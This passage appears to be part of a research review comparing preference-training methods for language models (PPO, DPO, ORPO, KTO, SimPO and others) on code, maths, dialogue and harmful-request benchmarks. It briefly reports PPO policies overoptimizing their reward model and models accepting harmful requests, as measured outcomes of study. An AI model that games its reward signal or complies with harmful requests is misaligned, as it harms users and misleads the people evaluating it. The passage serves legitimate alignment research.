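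PPO's success depended heavily on tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, the SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO's 34.2%. They then made three changes, adding them one at a time:

- Rescaling the advantages, which measure how much better an answer scored than expected, raised the figure to 38.1%.
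- Larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

So a researcher with the first version would have concluded that iterative DPO was better. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718. The final PPO model also had a moving reference model, which gave it more freedom to drift from its starting point than a DPO model with a fixed reference had.

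Xu and colleagues say PPO surpassed other methods in all cases, but their smallest code model, with 7 billion parameters, is an exception. At that size, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while the SFT model solved 30.0%.

### The same model and the same pairs

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, separately with DPO and PPO on the same preference pairs from each of five datasets. They averaged scores from 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

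| Preference data | Overall, DPO | Overall, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Its average lead on safety was 2.3 points, all of which came from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, DPO scored 0.2 points higher on safety on average.

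Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer toxic answers. If so, DPO and PPO both learned that preference, but PPO learned it less strongly. PPO's KL penalty may have limited the damage, or its reward model may have fitted the bad labels less closely. We can't tell which from one dataset of this kind, or whether PPO would also resist other flawed labels.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. They also enlarged PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, which made it much better at picking the best of several answers but raised the policy's overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the benefit was in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised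 its score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy was slightly worse overall.

PPO's advantage, which averaged 0.7 points, also varied by skill. PPO led by 2.9 points on code and 1.3 on reasoning, perhaps because PPO models were more likely to write out their reasoning. DPO led by 2.5 points on truthfulness, with the biggest difference, 8 points, on Nectar.

### ORPO on unfamiliar harmful requests

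The main test of ORPO comes from a student workshop paper by Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on general instructions, then trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general and safety preferences. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses PPO's reward model to select one of 16 answers from the SFT model.

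A larger Llama model judged whether each answer went along with a harmful request. One set of requests came from the same source as the safety training data. The other two, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, came from elsewhere. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model accepted when sampling at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes answers nearly deterministic:

| Method | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
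|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

ORPO was nearly as safe as PPO on familiar requests, but on DataAdvisor it accepted half the requests while PPO accepted almost none. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the training source would have missed this gap. DPO and PPO each led on one of the unfamiliar sets, so the results don't favour either overall.

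At the same temperature, the models trained with each of the four methods wrongly refused at most 2.7% of harmless requests, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything. The judge agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time on whether an answer had accepted a harmful request.

Best-of-16 sampling did much worse than PPO with the same reward model, accepting 73.9% of the DataAdvisor requests at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 2.0% for PPO. One reason could be that the SFT model never wrote a refusal for the reward model to pick, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The SFT model accepted 91.3% of the requests at this temperature, so if its answers were independent, all 16 would be acceptances only 23% of the time (0.913¹⁶), far less than 73.9%. Either refusals were concentrated on a few requests, or the reward model often scored them below acceptances. PPO may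 have learned to refuse on training prompts, where its reward model was reliable, and then generalized this to new ones.

DPO's safety came with wordier answers. On familiar instructions, the judge found DPO's answers at least as concise as a reference answer 49% of the time, compared with 64% for PPO and 65% for ORPO. These figures are less certain because the judge agreed with people on conciseness only 63.2% of the time. An appendix table also lists PPO's failure rate on this measure as 69%, but the other results imply 36%.

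### Does ORPO's imitation term explain the gap?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalizes poorly because its loss includes an SFT term. ORPO does put more weight on imitation than on avoiding bad answers. Suppose the preferred answer's tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.6, the dispreferred answer's tokens have one of 0.5, and λ is 0.5, which seems to be the setting they used. The gradient then raises the preferred answer's average log-probability with a weight of 1.5 and lowers the dispreferred answer's with a weight of 0.4. Two thirds of the 1.5 comes from imitation. DPO's gradient gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights. A model trained with ORPO might therefore learn how to answer the harmful requests in its data without learning as much about what makes an answer unacceptable.

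However, KTO has no SFT term, and it also accepted about a third of the unfamiliar requests. The comparison with the SFT model is also confounded, because that model never trained on the safety data. It would be better to compare against a model trained with SFT on the preferred safe answers, or to vary λ and measure whether safety on unfamiliar requests changes.

The ranking may also partly reflect how far each method's settings let it move from the starting model. That model accepted most harmful requests, so moving further from it could make a policy safer in this experiment. Janiak and colleagues tuned only PPO, adjusting its KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6 because wrong refusals rose steeply beyond that. They list a single configuration for each of the other methods. ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's, and KTO's β was five times DPO's, which could have held KTO closer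 to the starting model.

ORPO was also designed to replace a separate SFT stage, but here it started from a model that had already been through SFT. This makes the starting points equal but doesn't test ORPO as Hong and colleagues intended it to be used.

Janiak and colleagues ran a second experiment with Qwen2 instead of LLaMA, without PPO, and got a different ranking. At a temperature of 1.0, the DPO model accepted 42.4% of BeaverTails requests and 42.1% of DataAdvisor requests. The ORPO model accepted 47.6% and 59.8%, and the KTO model only 16.9% and 15.8%. ORPO was still the least safe of the three, but DPO's large advantage over it had mostly gone. DPO's strong results on unfamiliar requests therefore don't seem to be a general property of the method.

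### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in a single codebase, so that differences in implementation wouldn't affect the comparison. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct at four sizes, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at grade-school mathematics problems. The main results on new problems of the same kind were:

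| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (a version of GRPO) | 58.0% | Not run |

The ranking of the five offline methods almost exactly reversed between the two sizes. SimPO went from last to first and SFT from first to last. Only IPO and KTO kept their relative order.

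Much of the result at 7 billion parameters comes from formatting, because the test gave credit only for answers in the required format. Under a more flexible rule that looks for the answer anywhere, SimPO's score would be 4.9 points lower, at about 80.9%, and SFT's would be 3.9 points higher, at about 80.3%. This would shrink the gap between them from 9.4 points to less than one. Formatting mattered much less at 1.5 billion parameters, so SimPO's poor result there was probably real.

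SimPO's settings may have contributed to that result. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must be 5 higher than the other's to reach the margin. Its tokens must therefore be about 148 times as likely on average, which is an extreme target for two attempts at the same problem.

ORPO appears only in a separate comparison of DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs of each. ORPO had the highest average accuracy, 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO. The difference wasn't statistically significant after Li corrected for the 19 comparisons, and no other method was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse.

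Li concludes that changing the loss function adds only about one percentage point. The data don't support so strong a claim, since a test that can't confirm a four-point gain could miss other useful improvements. A bug also stopped different random seeds from changing the order of the training data. Li fixed it and repeated the main comparisons, and the rankings held. But 12 of the 20 methods in the larger comparison had identical final losses across all five runs, so the runs may lack the independence that the significance test assumes.

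These experiments test mathematics and don't include harmful requests, flattery or human labels. Differences between methods also nearly disappeared outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models differed by 19.3 points on the grade-school problems, but by only 0.5 points on harder mathematics and 0.5 points on average across three tests of general reasoning. ORPO's high rank in mathematics therefore doesn't contradict its poor result on harmful requests.

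### Wrong reference models and shifted preferences

PPO and DPO are also sensitive to different errors. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) derives upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. PPO's bound grows with the error in its reward model, while DPO's grows with the mismatch between its reference model and whatever generated the dataset's answers. This is consistent with DPO's poor performance with the Alpaca model on SafeRLHF, which improved after SFT on the dataset's safe answers.

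DRPO, the method the paper proposes, combines a preference model with an estimate of the reference model that produced the answers, so that each can correct the other's errors. Part of the upper limit on DRPO's error depends on the product of those two errors, which would be 0.01 if each were 0.1. The limits for PPO, DPO and DRPO are upper limits that rely on assumptions about coverage and model class, so they don't prove that PPO is unaffected by a poor reference model or that DPO must fail with one.

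In a test on Reddit summaries, using a reference model trained on a filtered part of the data, DRPO's summaries beat ORPO's in 57.5% of GPT-4o's comparisons. DRPO beat six other direct methods more often, from 63.5% to 98.5% of the time. ORPO's relatively good result makes sense because it doesn't use a reference model, so a poor one can't affect it. But CPO doesn't use one either and lost to DRPO 90% of the time, so omitting the reference model isn't enough to ensure a good result.

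On Anthropic's dialogues, a version of DRPO that used PPO's reward model beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. This suggests that DPO did better than PPO, the opposite of the result in the earlier GPT-4 comparison on the same dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues partly attribute PPO's poor result to preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. But DPO assumes the same formula, so this can't easily explain why PPO would do worse than DPO. Differences in tuning or in the quality of the reward model seem more likely causes.

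*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) measures how DPO performs when preferences change after training. The test uses texts labelled by emotion and varies the mixture of groups in the data, the wording of the prompts, and the rule that decides which answer is better. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, plain DPO ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly under the original conditions and 82.6% with all three changes. Accuracy fell less for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, from 88.8% to 87.4%.

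TPO, their variant of DPO, trains against unfavourable versions of all three changes and reduced the Qwen model's loss from 4.3 points to 1.7. Part of the method penalizes large positive gaps between implicit rewards, which gives each pair the same finite target as conservative DPO. On the Llama model, plain DPO ranked pairs better overall than two earlier methods designed for robustness, so adding protection against shifts doesn't always help.

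These tests measure how well a policy ranks answers it is given, which can differ greatly from the quality of the answers it writes. They show that DPO loses some accuracy when preferences change, but not whether it loses more than PPO or ORPO, since they include neither.

### Why the rankings disagree

One source of conflict is how well PPO optimizes its reward. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across several strengths of regularization, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward.

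DPO's lead shows that this version of PPO fell short of its own optimum, not that DPO has a better goal. With the true reward, PPO optimizes the trade-off shown on the graph, so no method could beat a perfectly trained PPO policy. Xu and colleagues' gains from tuning show that such shortfalls can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, says that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks if developers tune it carefully.

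The reward model can also determine which method does better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that both DPO and DPO with an SFT term improved Alpaca-7B more than PPO did, because PPO badly overoptimized its reward model. Xu and colleagues also started from a model trained on Alpaca, but their PPO policy was far safer than their DPO policy. Both results are plausible, since PPO can do worse if its reward model fails on the policy's answers, as can DPO if its preference pairs are unlike those answers.

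The tests also place different demands on the models. Ivison and colleagues' starting model was already safe, so most datasets left little room for either method to improve it. Janiak and colleagues' starting model accepted most unfamiliar harmful requests, so even moderate differences in training could have a large effect. Li's models had to learn a particular answer format, which some methods taught much better than others. A single ranking of PPO, DPO and ORPO would have to average over these conditions, so it would depend on which ones it included.

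### The comparison that is missing

Overoptimization in PPO, DPO and ORPO should be compared at equal KL divergence and scored by the same gold standard, but no published study appears to have done this. The movie-review experiment comes closest, but it predates ORPO. *AlphaDPO* (2024) also argues for considering KL divergence, since a slightly higher win rate may not justify a much larger drift, but it compares only SimPO and a new variant of DPO.

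The experiment could use Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, starting every policy from the same SFT model and training DPO and ORPO directly on the pairs used to fit PPO's proxy reward model. The researchers would vary β for PPO and DPO. ORPO has no setting that directly controls KL divergence, so they would vary its λ, learning rate and length of training instead. They would then measure how far each policy had moved from the SFT model and plot its gold score against that distance, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The plots would show whether ORPO's gold score peaks earlier than the others' or falls faster afterwards.

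Sweeps of small models can be affordable. Li estimates that all 240 runs cost about $705. In larger sweeps, *Back-to-Basics Revisited* benchmarks sixteen RLHF algorithms with extensive searches over their settings, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,500 runs of 17 algorithms, according to Li.

Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would not be perfectly fair, because Gao and colleagues found that the same distance can represent different amounts of optimization. Two policies at the same distance from the SFT model can also have changed in different ways. For example, one may write longer answers while the other refuses more requests. The experiment would therefore need to measure length, refusals and flattery alongside the gold score, and to repeat the runs at more than one model size.
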